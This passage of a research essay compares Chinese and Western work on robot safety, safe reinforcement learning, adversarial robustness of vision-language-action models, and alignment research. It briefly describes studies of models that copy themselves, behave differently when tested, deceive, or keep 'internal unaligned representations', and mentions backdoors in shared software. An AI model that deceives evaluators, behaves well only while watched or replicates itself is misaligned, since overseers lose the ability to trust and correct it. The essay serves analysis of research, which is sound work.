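Newer benchmarks cover more situations. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that yes-or-no judgements and rule-following don't show whether a model understands a hazard. Their team, from Hong Kong, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, built 1,092 tasks based on a single moment, 540 based on a longer sequence, and 40,000 training examples. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) has 3,403 robot scenarios in seven groups, ranging from physical contact with people and animals to behaviour under uncertainty. One group tests whether a robot refuses to disable a safety system. This test involves both meanings of safety, because an emergency stop can't protect people if the robot will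 switch it off on request.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, examines models that control movement directly. Such a model may complete its task and still strike a person nearby, touch a hot surface or crush something fragile. These errors would not appear in a planner's list of steps, because they happen in the movement between steps.

### SafeVLA and its five hazards

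Most of these tests only measure the problem. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove it through training, using the constrained optimisation that Yang Yaodong's team at Peking University had already applied to simulated robots and chatbots. *SafeVLA* was presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

The researchers began with SPOC, a VLA model that had learned by imitation in simulation, and gave it three household tasks: find an object, pick one up, or find one and pick it up. The simulator used 150,000 computer-generated homes and 800,000 object models. The researchers deliberately included situations that tend to cause accidents, and defined five hazards in code. For example, the code records a "blind spot" violation when the robot hits something that has recently gone out of view. Each violation adds a cost of 1. A Lagrangian method then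 trains the model to complete tasks while keeping its average cost under a limit.

The comparison model, FLaRe, starts from the same kind of imitation-trained model and is then trained with RL only for task success. A variant also subtracts the cost from the reward.

| Task | SafeVLA: success / cost | FLaRe: success / cost | FLaRe with penalty: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 86.5% / 1.9 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 |
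| Pick up | 92.8% / 0.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7% / 8.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report that safety cost fell by 83.58% and success rose by 3.85%. The first figure matches the fall in the total cost across the three tasks, so it mostly reflects the hardest task. The gain in success is relative, equal to about 3 percentage points. It is still a good result, because the usual worry is that a safer robot will get less done.

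The limit was fairly generous. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached by the end of its training, which for the first task means about 2.3 violations per run. They explain that this avoids an arbitrary number, but it defines acceptable behaviour relative to an unsafe robot. An engineer applying ISO 13482 would instead derive the limit from the possible injury.

A breakdown by hazard shows where the improvement came from:

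| Hazard | What the robot does | FLaRe: average cost | SafeVLA: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a tight space | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | Hits something it saw a moment ago | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | Damages delicate things near its target | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | Knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on an edge | 0.220 | 0.055 |
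| Dangerous equipment | Touches a hot stove or exposed wiring | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, so most of SafeVLA's improvement comes from bumping into walls and furniture less often. Contact with dangerous equipment was rare for both models but more common for SafeVLA than for FLaRe. Every violation adds 1 to the cost, so a bump against a door frame counts as much as a falling knife. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would need violations to be weighted by severity. None of the five hazard definitions refers to people, although the paper's abstract lists harm to humans as one of the dangers of these models.

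### Safe failures and unfamiliar dangers

SafeVLA behaved particularly safely on tasks it couldn't complete. In a set of tasks with unfamiliar goals and instructions, where every model failed almost every time, FLaRe had an average cost of 71.7 and SafeVLA only 2.2. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop. With garbled instructions, its success rate on the first task fell from 86.5% to 29.6%, but its cost rose only from 1.9 to 2.5. A robot that stops when it can't finish a task is much easier to live with than one that keeps ramming a door, but both would get the same score on a benchmark that counts only completed tasks.

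Zhang and colleagues' statistics don't clearly support their conclusion that safety had become largely independent of success. The correlation between cost and success was weaker for SafeVLA (−0.18) than for FLaRe (−0.39). They dismissed SafeVLA's correlation because its p-value of 0.014 was above their threshold of 0.01, but it would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. They also found no SafeVLA run with a cost above 10 in one analysis, but the average cost was 15.3 when they changed the colours in the hardest task.

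The SafeVLA paper also tests whether the model learned caution in general or only the five rules. GPT-4 examined the recordings and proposed five new categories, such as collisions with doors and falling objects. SafeVLA's total cost in these categories was 0.53, against 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original five rules already covered between 95% and 100% of the violations in the new categories. The test therefore shows that the original rules cover collisions well, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar dangers.

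Much of SafeVLA's safety came from the choice of training scenes, which included risky situations. A model trained with the same algorithm in simplified one-room scenes without those situations had a safety cost of 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

Later researchers have focused on the average limit. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which retests SafeVLA models, counts a run as a safe success only if the robot completes the task with no violations. *ShieldVLA* reports 57% less cost than SafeVLA on average over five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training a model with penalties does not guarantee that it will behave well. Its method leaves the VLA model unchanged and adds a layer that enforces explicit physical limits while the robot moves, much like the older filters based on barrier functions. *VLSA* reports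 a 59% improvement in avoiding obstacles and a 17% increase in task success.

### Altered images and words

A robot can also fail because its input has changed. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), Yan, Xie and colleagues studied this with OpenVLA, a widely used open model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks. They altered the instruction, the camera image, or the match between the two, and counted how often the robot failed its task. Three of the six authors, including the first, work at Westlake University in Hangzhou.

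| What the researchers altered | Average failure rate, by type of alteration |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 40% to 82% |
| Noise across the image | 48% to 85% |
| A small region of the image | 75% to 100% |
| The match between image and words | 96% to 100% |

In a later paper from the same group, OpenVLA failed about 30% of LIBERO tasks without any interference, so a failure rate of 40% with interference may be only slightly worse than normal. Failure rates of 96% to 100% clearly show an effect.

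Some of the failures happened without an attacker. In one example, the instruction referred to a black bowl as "the one", and the robot reached for the wrong object. People often talk like this, and a warehouse worker who says "put it over there" expects the robot to understand.

Yan and colleagues measured failed tasks, not harm, so their study is good evidence that the model is fragile but only indirect evidence that it is dangerous. An arm that freezes above the table fails the task but is probably safe, while an arm that sweeps a glass to the floor before it finds the bowl may still succeed. SafeVLA's results with garbled instructions show how far task failure and harm can diverge.

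Members of the same group then worked on a defence in *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026), where they trained models in two stages. In the first, the model trained on increasingly distorted instructions and then on increasingly distorted images. In the second, it returned to clean data, because a model that has learned to ignore distortions may also ignore details that matter. They tested 28 kinds of distortion, 12 to the instructions and 16 to the images, and kept some of them out of training.

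| OpenVLA's success rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed words, kinds seen in training | 47.1% | 68.1% |
| Disturbed words, new kinds | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| Disturbed images, kinds seen in training | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| Disturbed images, new kinds | 68.6% | 68.6% |

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the training helped with words much more than with images, and made practically no difference for new kinds of visual disturbance. Mixing clean and distorted data in a single stage gave slightly worse results in all four rows, which supports their two-stage design. Under heavy image noise, a rival method, RobustVLA, had a 60.9% success rate against 1.0% for theirs, probably because its training included stronger noise. Each model seems to cope with roughly the disturbances it was trained on.

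Another model, $\pi_0$, succeeded about 90% of the time on clean instructions. When the instruction also mentioned objects unrelated to the task, it succeeded 3% of the time before the training and 23% afterwards. A user who adds irrelevant details could therefore make this robot fail almost as often as an attacker could.

*SafeVerse* (Wang, 2026) proposes tailoring such practice more closely to the place where a robot will work. The system turns a short video of a real room into an interactive copy built on the video game Minecraft. Researchers can then lock a door, move the furniture or change an object's appearance to mislead the robot. When the robot fails, it trains in the altered room until it succeeds. In the main example, a chair blocks the robot's path, and the robot learns to find another route or move the chair.

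This is an attractive idea for a warehouse whose layout changes every week, but Wang supports it with demonstrations and gives no success rates. Minecraft can represent some dangers better than others. A blocky copy of a room can show that a path is blocked, but not how hard a robot's arm presses on someone's hand. In the chair example, a robot that has learned to move whatever is in its way should first check whether anyone is sitting on the chair.

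### What has to be aligned with what?

The robot papers use the word "alignment" for several things besides making an AI system pursue what people intend. Zhang and colleagues begin with human values and then define "safety alignment" as training under cost limits. For Yan and colleagues, alignment means that the model matches words in the instruction to parts of the image, such as "black bowl" to the pixels that show the bowl. Xie and colleagues "re-align" a model by training it on clean data again.

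A robot that hears "put the eggs in the microwave and turn it on" could be aligned in any of these senses:

| Sense of alignment | What has to agree | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Human intentions | Behaviour and what the person wants | Point out that the eggs may explode |
| Cost limits | Behaviour and a list of violations | Go ahead, unless the list covers eggs in microwaves |
| Images and words | The instruction and the camera image | Find the right eggs and the right microwave, and cook them |
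| Clean data | The model and its ordinary training examples | Cook them as reliably as before the robustness training |

Safety in the technical sense is a precondition for safety in the broader sense, because a robot that can't match words to objects can't do what anyone intends. But better matching also makes a robot more reliable at carrying out a harmful request. Yin and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the language model behind their planners. Stronger models completed more of the harmless tasks without becoming much more cautious.

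This shift in meaning doesn't appear to be unique to Chinese research. Computer-vision researchers everywhere talk about aligning images with text, and did so before alignment became a common name for a branch of AI safety. Still, anyone who searches for Chinese alignment research by keyword will find papers on all four subjects. They could easily take a title such as *When Alignment Fails* to mean that the paper is about machines that pursue the wrong goals.

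### From a simulated kitchen to a real one

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. The 2026 review of agent benchmarks found that robot safety tests remain concentrated in household simulators, and *AGENTSAFE* left physical robots to future work. The simulator that Yin and colleagues used can't represent a wet surface, so they had GPT-4 judge from the plan whether pouring water would have worked. In *IS-Bench*, nothing changes unless the robot changes it, so the tests leave out hazards such as a child running into the kitchen.

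Failures of judgement in simulation probably carry over to real robots. If a planner leaves out the step of turning off a simulated stove, there is little reason to expect it to include that step with a real one. Success carries over less well, because a real robot can make the right decision and still slip, misjudge a distance or grip too hard.

The tests on real robots are small. Zhang and colleagues ran the pick-up task on a two-armed machine and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they published only videos, without counts. For the transfer, they converted the camera images into estimates of each object's position, so the real robot didn't face the full difficulty of interpreting raw images. They also note that SPOC, the model they started from, had a 56% real-world success rate in earlier work.

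Xie and colleagues report counts for two tasks, with ten attempts under each condition. When they disturbed the instruction, the trained model put a carrot in a bowl in all ten attempts, while the original model failed every time. On a task with a cube and a plate, the trained model succeeded only twice with a disturbed instruction, and successes with a clean instruction fell from eight to six after training. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited.

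A robot that succeeds in ten runs out of ten may still be unreliable, because one with a true success rate of only 74% would do so about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone in fewer than one run in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without an injury. They could not carry out the early runs with people in the room, so simulation will remain necessary, along with speed limits and emergency stops that work whatever the model outputs. Contests may add some physical evidence. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists one with real-world challenges, ATEC2026.

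## How do Chinese priorities compare with those of Western alignment research?

A Chinese paper on braking distances and an American paper on deceptive chatbots differ in both country and discipline, so comparing them can't show whether country or discipline matters more. It is fairer to compare safe RL in China with safe RL in the West first, and then compare both with alignment research. Any difference found in the first comparison is more likely to be national.

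### Safe RL in two places

Wang, Wang and Cheng took both a definition and a way of classifying methods from García and Fernández, whose 2015 survey from Madrid sorted safe RL methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. The Chinese survey keeps both classes and adds offline RL, which became a large field only after 2015.

The closest Western counterpart in control engineering is *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2022 review by Lukas Brunke and colleagues, most of them in Toronto. It describes three levels of safety. At the lowest level, training encourages the robot to respect a limit; at the middle level, the robot respects it with a set probability; and at the highest, it always does. The Chinese survey lists limits on average cost, limits on the probability of a breach, and limits that apply at every moment, which is nearly the same order.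 Both reviews take the robot's task as given and cover ways to carry it out without damage.

Chinese and Western researchers also use each other's methods and tests. Researchers in Beijing compare their algorithms with CPO, which comes from Berkeley, and for years they used OpenAI's Safety Gym. Milan Ganai and colleagues in California took up the Tsinghua group's reachability formulation in their 2024 survey. The industrial trials on Chinese boilers and American cooling systems are similar. Each side has researchers who have worked on both safe RL and alignment, such as Dario Amodei and Yang Yaodong.

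Goal specification, the problem of telling a machine what people want, may be an exception. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a model in which a robot doesn't know its reward and has to learn it from a person who does. The Chinese safe RL surveys don't make any such idea central. But such work isn't typical of Western robotics either. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, examined three groups of about 4,000 papers in total on reward learning and found that they belonged to research on human-robot interaction. Much of that research seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

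### Safe RL beside alignment research

| | Safe RL in China | Safe RL in the West | Western alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A machine that breaks a known limit | The same | A system that pursues the wrong goal or hides what it is doing |
| Who defines the goal | The engineer, usually before training | The same | Disputed: users, developers or society, through feedback and written principles |
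| Guarantee sought | A proof or a measured rate of staying within the limit | The same | Evidence from tests, attempted attacks and study of the model's inner workings |
| Place of testing | Simulators, some vehicles and power stations | Simulators, laboratory robots, some cooling systems | Mostly language models in staged tasks |
| Deception and loss of control | Rarely discussed | Rarely discussed | Central |

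The first two columns are nearly the same, but the third differs from both. Even the phrase "loss of control" has different meanings, since aircraft engineers use it for a stalled plane that no longer responds to its controls, while alignment researchers use it for an AI system that its operators can't correct or shut down. The Chinese word *shikong* (失控) has the same two uses.

Roytburg and Miller trace Western AI safety research, the third column, to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. They also describe the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing such disasters as a moral priority. Control engineering did not start from either of these influences, whether in Munich or Beijing.

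Western research is also split, between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of co-author links joined people from the same camp. They didn't compare countries, and none of the conferences specialises in robotics or control, so Western robotics engineers would be nearly as rare in their data as Chinese ones.

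### What the publication counts include

Early counts suggested that Chinese researchers were strong in robustness and weaker elsewhere. In a February 2022 study, Toner and Acharya searched for groups of papers that cite one another. They found that Chinese robustness research grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, though American papers still outnumbered Chinese ones. China was well behind in interpretability and came third in reward learning, after the United States and the European Union. In a talk that same month, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability instead of topics closer to alignment, such as goal specification.

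These observations are weaker evidence about robots than they seem. Toner and Acharya defined robustness as keeping AI systems within safe limits under all conditions, and their search terms for it included "safe exploration". That would place most Chinese safe RL under robustness. However, their largest robustness group, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with inputs altered to fool a model, and none of the 13 groups on their shortlist was mainly about safe RL. Ng's remark is also out of date, because her own organisation found that by 2024 alignment was the most common direction in Chinese work on large models.

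The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET at Georgetown, uses a much broader definition. A machine learning model selects articles on anything close to AI safety or security, with some false positives. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. Thirty per cent had authors at American organisations, 18% at European ones and 12% at Chinese ones. Among the most-cited tenth, the American share was 44% and the Chinese share 18%. The data omit articles published only in Chinese. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, also put the Chinese share at 12%, so this broad measure shows no surge in that share up to 2023.

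ETO also maps groups of papers by their citations. An informal search of that map found only eight safety-related groups in which more than 10% of papers were Chinese. Their topics included altered inputs, explainability and safe RL. The safe RL group contained both work on constrained optimisation and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a founding paper of modern alignment research. Chinese papers made up a smaller share of other groups, including those on prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a language model, and on models' inner mechanisms.

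Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) has a narrower scope, counting only papers on frontier models with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It takes "frontier models" to mean mainly large models and AI for scientific research. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures from Concordia AI's latest report.

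| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI safety and security, broadly defined | 2018–2023 | About 5,400, or 75 a month |
| *The State of AI Safety in China* | Safety of frontier models | Seven months from April 2023 | 6 a month |
| *The State of AI Safety in China* | Safety of frontier models | The following six months | Nearly 15 a month |
| EconoTimes, from Concordia AI | Safety of frontier models | June 2025 | About 36 |
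| EconoTimes, from Concordia AI | Safety of frontier models | April 2026 | 57 |

The ETO figure in the table is 12% of 45,000, divided by 72 months. It is more than ten times Concordia's monthly count for 2023, which shows how much the count depends on the definition.

Concordia's count leaves out most research on safe robots. Its 2024 report says the rule excludes many safety papers on smaller models. The studies of the braking car, the distillation column and the Safety Gym robots all use small networks, so they wouldn't qualify. A study of a robot that follows instructions might, because the robot runs on a large model. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a visit in July 2026, Nathan Labenz uses Concordia's database to show that Chinese output has grown from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60. The episode's examples include *When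 Alignment Fails* and *STRONG-VLA*, which suggests that papers on VLA models count.

If the 2024 rule still applies, the steep growth is in research on large models. It doesn't show that control engineers have changed their minds about what safety is. It also doesn't support a precise comparison with the United States. Labenz asked two chatbots for an American equivalent, and their estimates ranged from 50 to a few hundred papers a month.

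### Departments and industrial money

Discipline explains the contents of safe RL papers better than country does. Chinese safe RL papers mostly treat safety as a limit on a fixed task, but in Chinese research on language models, Fudan's survey of reward hacking and Peking University's alignment survey deal directly with wrong goals. This is true even though the Peking team kept its constrained optimisation when it moved to chatbots. Judging by the reviews, control engineers in Toronto write no more about intentions than those in Beijing.

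A country with many robot engineers and few alignment researchers would still have different priorities on average, even if each discipline worked the same way everywhere. Labenz had the impression that Chinese researchers focus much more on robotics than American ones do. That is plausible because China has so many factories and robot makers, but none of the counts measures it. Concordia excludes most of the robot work, and ETO doesn't separate it from the rest.

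Industrial funding helps explain the choice of test site, since power companies in China and data-centre owners in the West will both pay for efficiency. Companies also fund research across borders, as Toyota does through its joint research centre with Tsinghua. This funding encourages researchers everywhere to work on harms that customers can already identify.

### Universities in place of non-profits

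Chinese and Western alignment researchers work in different kinds of institutions. According to EconoTimes, 20 of the 28 key groups in Concordia's 2026 report are at universities, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab helped write about one paper in ten. In the United States, much early alignment research came from small non-profits that needed to convince only one wealthy donor. But only one of the four institutions behind *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, OpenAI, was then a non-profit research company, so Labenz overstates the sector's role when he credits it with the whole Western field.

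Chinese law makes it difficult to fund safety research through philanthropy, as happens in America. Foreign non-profits must either register an office or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, whose bank account has to handle the money. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law states that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Nick Corvino, whose essay EconoTimes discusses, describes independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". Donation statistics can't confirm this because they have no category for AI safety. They put gifts for scientific research as a whole at 14.6 billion yuan in 2023.

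Academic careers favour questions that can produce a publishable result within a few years, so remote catastrophes are an awkward subject. Labenz asked a Chinese professor with many safety papers whether, over lunch, colleagues compared estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario of runaway AI development, was "too political" to discuss much.

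This explanation fits the tone and later start of Chinese alignment research. It doesn't explain the difference between safe RL and alignment, because safe RL comes from universities in both China and the West. It would also lead us to expect few Chinese papers on deception or on machines that copy themselves, but Chinese academics now publish on both. The institutional difference may be shrinking too. In July 2026, Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub whose organisers said neither the government nor the university funded it.

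### What officials mean by control

Chinese leaders often talk about controlling AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping's April 2025 call to guarantee AI's "safety, reliability and controllability". A 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and an official but non-binding governance framework now includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

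Research on keeping a machine within limits doesn't seem to be an answer to such calls, because the dates don't fit well. Altman's book on constrained decision processes appeared in 1999, and Zhu Fei's group published its method in 2019. The government's wording is older than 2025, since the national AI plan of 2017 already asked for safe, reliable and controllable development. But control theorists have used the word "controllable" since the 1960s, to describe a system whose inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time.

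Chinese officials also use the word "safety" differently. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is about control against speed. Control here chiefly means the Party's command over information, data and social order. Lee's best evidence is a September 2026 essay by the minister of state security, who lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. A barrier function on a robot arm doesn't address that risk. State priorities may well influence which projects get grants, but that doesn't mean they determine what researchers put in a cost function.

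The official emphasis fits language-model research better. Labenz found that the Chinese safety community firmly favours corrigibility, meaning that a model accepts correction and follows clear rules. Some Western developers also try to give a model good character, as Anthropic does with a written constitution. Labenz asked several people about a Confucian equivalent and found nobody working on one. One professor replied that his generation were all engineers and hadn't studied philosophy.

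This may be the clearest national difference, but the evidence is two weeks of conversations with people whom Labenz doesn't name. The professor's answer also suggests that academic discipline explains some of the difference. Chinese researchers do test for values. The Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark, for example, checks whether a model's responses respect harmony as well as the usual standards of harmlessness.

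Regulation creates another difference that academic discipline can't explain. Chinese rules apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public, including any filters around the model. American safety researchers more often ask what a hostile user could do with the model alone. Several people told Labenz that the largest models need so much hardware that a disturbed individual could hardly run one. That is a fair point about individuals, but it is less reassuring about organisations that can rent the hardware.

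### The 45-degree line

The best-known Chinese principle on the subject comes from Zhou Bowen, the director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Lab. In a 2024 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he proposed that safety should rise with capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer should stay on or above the line

$$\text{safety}=\text{capability}$$

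which climbs at 45 degrees. The principle is easy to remember, and it forbids a developer to improve capability first and leave safety for later.

Its weakness is that it depends on how capability and safety are measured. The car in the emergency-braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but 160 metres to stop from 40 metres per second. If capability means top speed and safety means the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle, doubling both keeps the car on its line but makes it more dangerous, because its stopping distance quadruples. Most of the difficulty is in choosing scales on which equal steps in capability and safety are really equal.

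Concordia AI tried to measure something similar for 47 frontier models, with scores for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. According to Labenz, the closed models, which are mostly American, are at or slightly above the line, while the open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. He attributes most of the American lead to OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores are composites, and he did not investigate what a given score means for a model's behaviour.

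The Chinese preference for constraints is older than the speech, so the principle can't have caused it. But the principle helps explain why speculative research gets little attention. Labenz reads it as also implying that there is little point in building safety far ahead of capabilities. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did almost the opposite when they wrote about superintelligence before anyone could build a useful chatbot. Control engineers usually work on a particular machine, so they would probably find Zhou's approach natural in any country.

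### Intentions or guarantees?

Critics of the constrained approach say it leaves out intentions. Ng implied this in 2022 by ranking goal specification closer to alignment than robustness is. The warehouse robot that scans one box all day breaks no limit. A system that behaves well only while watched would also meet every limit its engineers measure.

Some Chinese researchers now share this criticism. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, one of the 2026 papers that Labenz discusses, says current methods often neglect the gap between a model's outward compliance and its "internal unaligned representations". Labenz jokingly calls the sentence a total victory for LessWrong, the American web forum where much of alignment research began.

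Control engineers can reply that alignment researchers rarely make claims specific enough to be held to. An engineer can state that a car will stop 10 metres short of an obstacle, and under what assumptions about its brakes, while a benchmark score for honesty comes with no such margin. Roytburg and Miller report a related Western criticism that alignment researchers use benchmarks and staged attacks as stand-ins for the values they care about, a practice critics call "safetywashing".

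Some Western researchers want guarantees for the same reason. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper led by David Dalrymple, proposes a model of the world, a description of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within that description. This is close to a robot's shield, but the world to be modeled is much larger. *R²AI*, a 2025 paper from the Shanghai AI Lab with Zhou Bowen as last author, cites the proposal in its opening paragraph. The dispute therefore exists within both countries.

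Each side's priorities suit a different kind of machine. Guarantees are more useful for a boiler or a delivery robot on a fixed route, where engineers can list the dangers and measure quantities such as braking distance. They are less useful for a household robot that takes any instruction, because nobody has a formula for "do not mislead the owner". A stronger proof wouldn't have helped GPT-4o notice the oil bottle beside the stove in *IS-Bench*.

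### How far have the two fields converged?

Labenz lists Chinese papers that closely resemble Western ones. A December 2024 paper tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, which Palisade Research also studies in the United States. *Evaluation Faking*, from May 2025, examined whether models behave differently when they are being tested, a question Anthropic and others have also studied. *DeceptionBench*, from October 2025, resembles work by Apollo Research in London. At an event around the 2026 conference in Shanghai, Chinese researchers presented a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a network that a developer can switch off. AE Studio and Anthropic had published a similar technique that month.

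Researchers at the opening of Tsinghua's safety hub named Apollo, Palisade and several other Western organisations as sources for their work. The organisers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. One of the hub's five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua.

Other institutions have moved in the same direction. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the 2025 founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, its founding members include Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The Institute of Automation is a long-standing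 centre of control research, so the two disciplines are both represented in the association.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI also published a framework for managing risks from frontier models, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues compare such frameworks with European and American rules and see convergence. In spring 2026 Zhou Bowen became chair of a working group under the national committee for AI security standards and, as *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". His call goes further than a strict reading of his own 45-degree line.

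The resemblance between papers is good evidence that Chinese researchers know and use Western ideas. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because Labenz picked his examples for their similarity. A fairer test would be to draw papers at random from both countries and have readers guess where each one came from. The two robot papers he picked, *When Alignment Fails* and *STRONG-VLA*, show the least change from earlier Chinese work. They study altered images and words, an area where Chinese researchers were already prominent in 2020.

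Companies and officials have moved less than academics. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) covers a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results specific to that model, nine of them by launch. The companies may have run private tests, and the article gives no equivalent figure for American firms. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul international safety commitments had fulfilled them, though it also calls compliance elsewhere patchy.

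Official opinion on loss of control over AI is mixed. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged it as a risk. *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier report from a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Lee adds that the researchers most concerned with frontier risks appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

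Almost all of this convergence concerns language models and the software agents built on them. In control engineering, Chinese and Western researchers already used the same models, and neither group has moved far towards the concerns of alignment. In 2026, for example, the Tsinghua group was still working out which states a pendulum can start from and stay safe. The concerns of control engineering and alignment are most likely to overlap in robots that follow instructions, because these robots can hit someone if their language models misinterpret an order.

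## What technical work can the two sides share, and what stands in the way?

Chinese and Western researchers already share a good deal of work on safe robots. Gu and colleagues, who worked in Munich, Beijing, Shanghai and London, published their review of safe RL in 2024 in a journal of the IEEE, an engineering society based in New York. Anyone can download Peking University's Safety-Gymnasium, which builds on OpenAI's Safety Gym. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign author.

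Scientists from both sides have also agreed on priorities. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore and produced the Singapore Consensus, which sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems in use. Building a trustworthy system starts with specification, or deciding what the system should do, and the warehouse robot's belt trick is a failure at that step. In July 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement in Shanghai at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They asked governments to require safety assurances from developers, agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, and fund research on systems that are safe by design.

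Neither document binds a government or a company. Bucknall and colleagues would call both documents coordination, in which the parties agree on goals and pursue them separately. In a collaboration, the parties do the work together, as Gu and colleagues did. Writing robot standards is also a collaboration. China and the United States both vote on the robotics committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where experts from competing companies draft the safety rules together.

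### Four questions about a joint project

Bucknall and colleagues propose that rivals ask four questions before they work together on AI safety:

1. Would the work advance AI capabilities in general? RLHF, for example, makes language models more useful as well as safer. The paper they cite on this is Safe RLHF, which raised a chatbot's helpfulness rating more than its harmlessness rating.
2. Would it help one rival more than the other? Methods that draw the best possible performance out of a model during a test can also improve the model in use.
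3. Would it expose sensitive information? A joint study of how AI might attack a power grid requires knowledge of the grid.
4. Would it give a partner a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas. They find verification well suited to cooperation, because a partner can often check a claim about an AI system without learning anything else. Shared protocols are also well suited, because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Cooperating on infrastructure and evaluation methods is harder, though not impossible.

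The test compares risks but not benefits, so a harmless project with no benefit would pass. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, but a Chinese official could ask the same questions about an American partner.

### Which robot research passes?

Bucknall and colleagues wrote mainly about large AI models. Applied to research on robots and faulty rewards, their questions give these answers:

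| Joint work | Speeds up capabilities? | Favours one side? | Exposes secrets? | Opens a way to do harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RL benchmarks | Slightly | Hardly, if public | No, if simulated | Tampered code | Pass |
| Robot safety standards | No | Possibly some companies | No | Biased drafting | Pass |
| Reward-hacking test sets | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes, if they come from company training | Training to the test | Pass for simulated robots, conditional for leading models |
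| Verified safety controllers | Yes | Probably | Yes, for real machines | Reveals how the machine will react | Fail, but the general methods pass |

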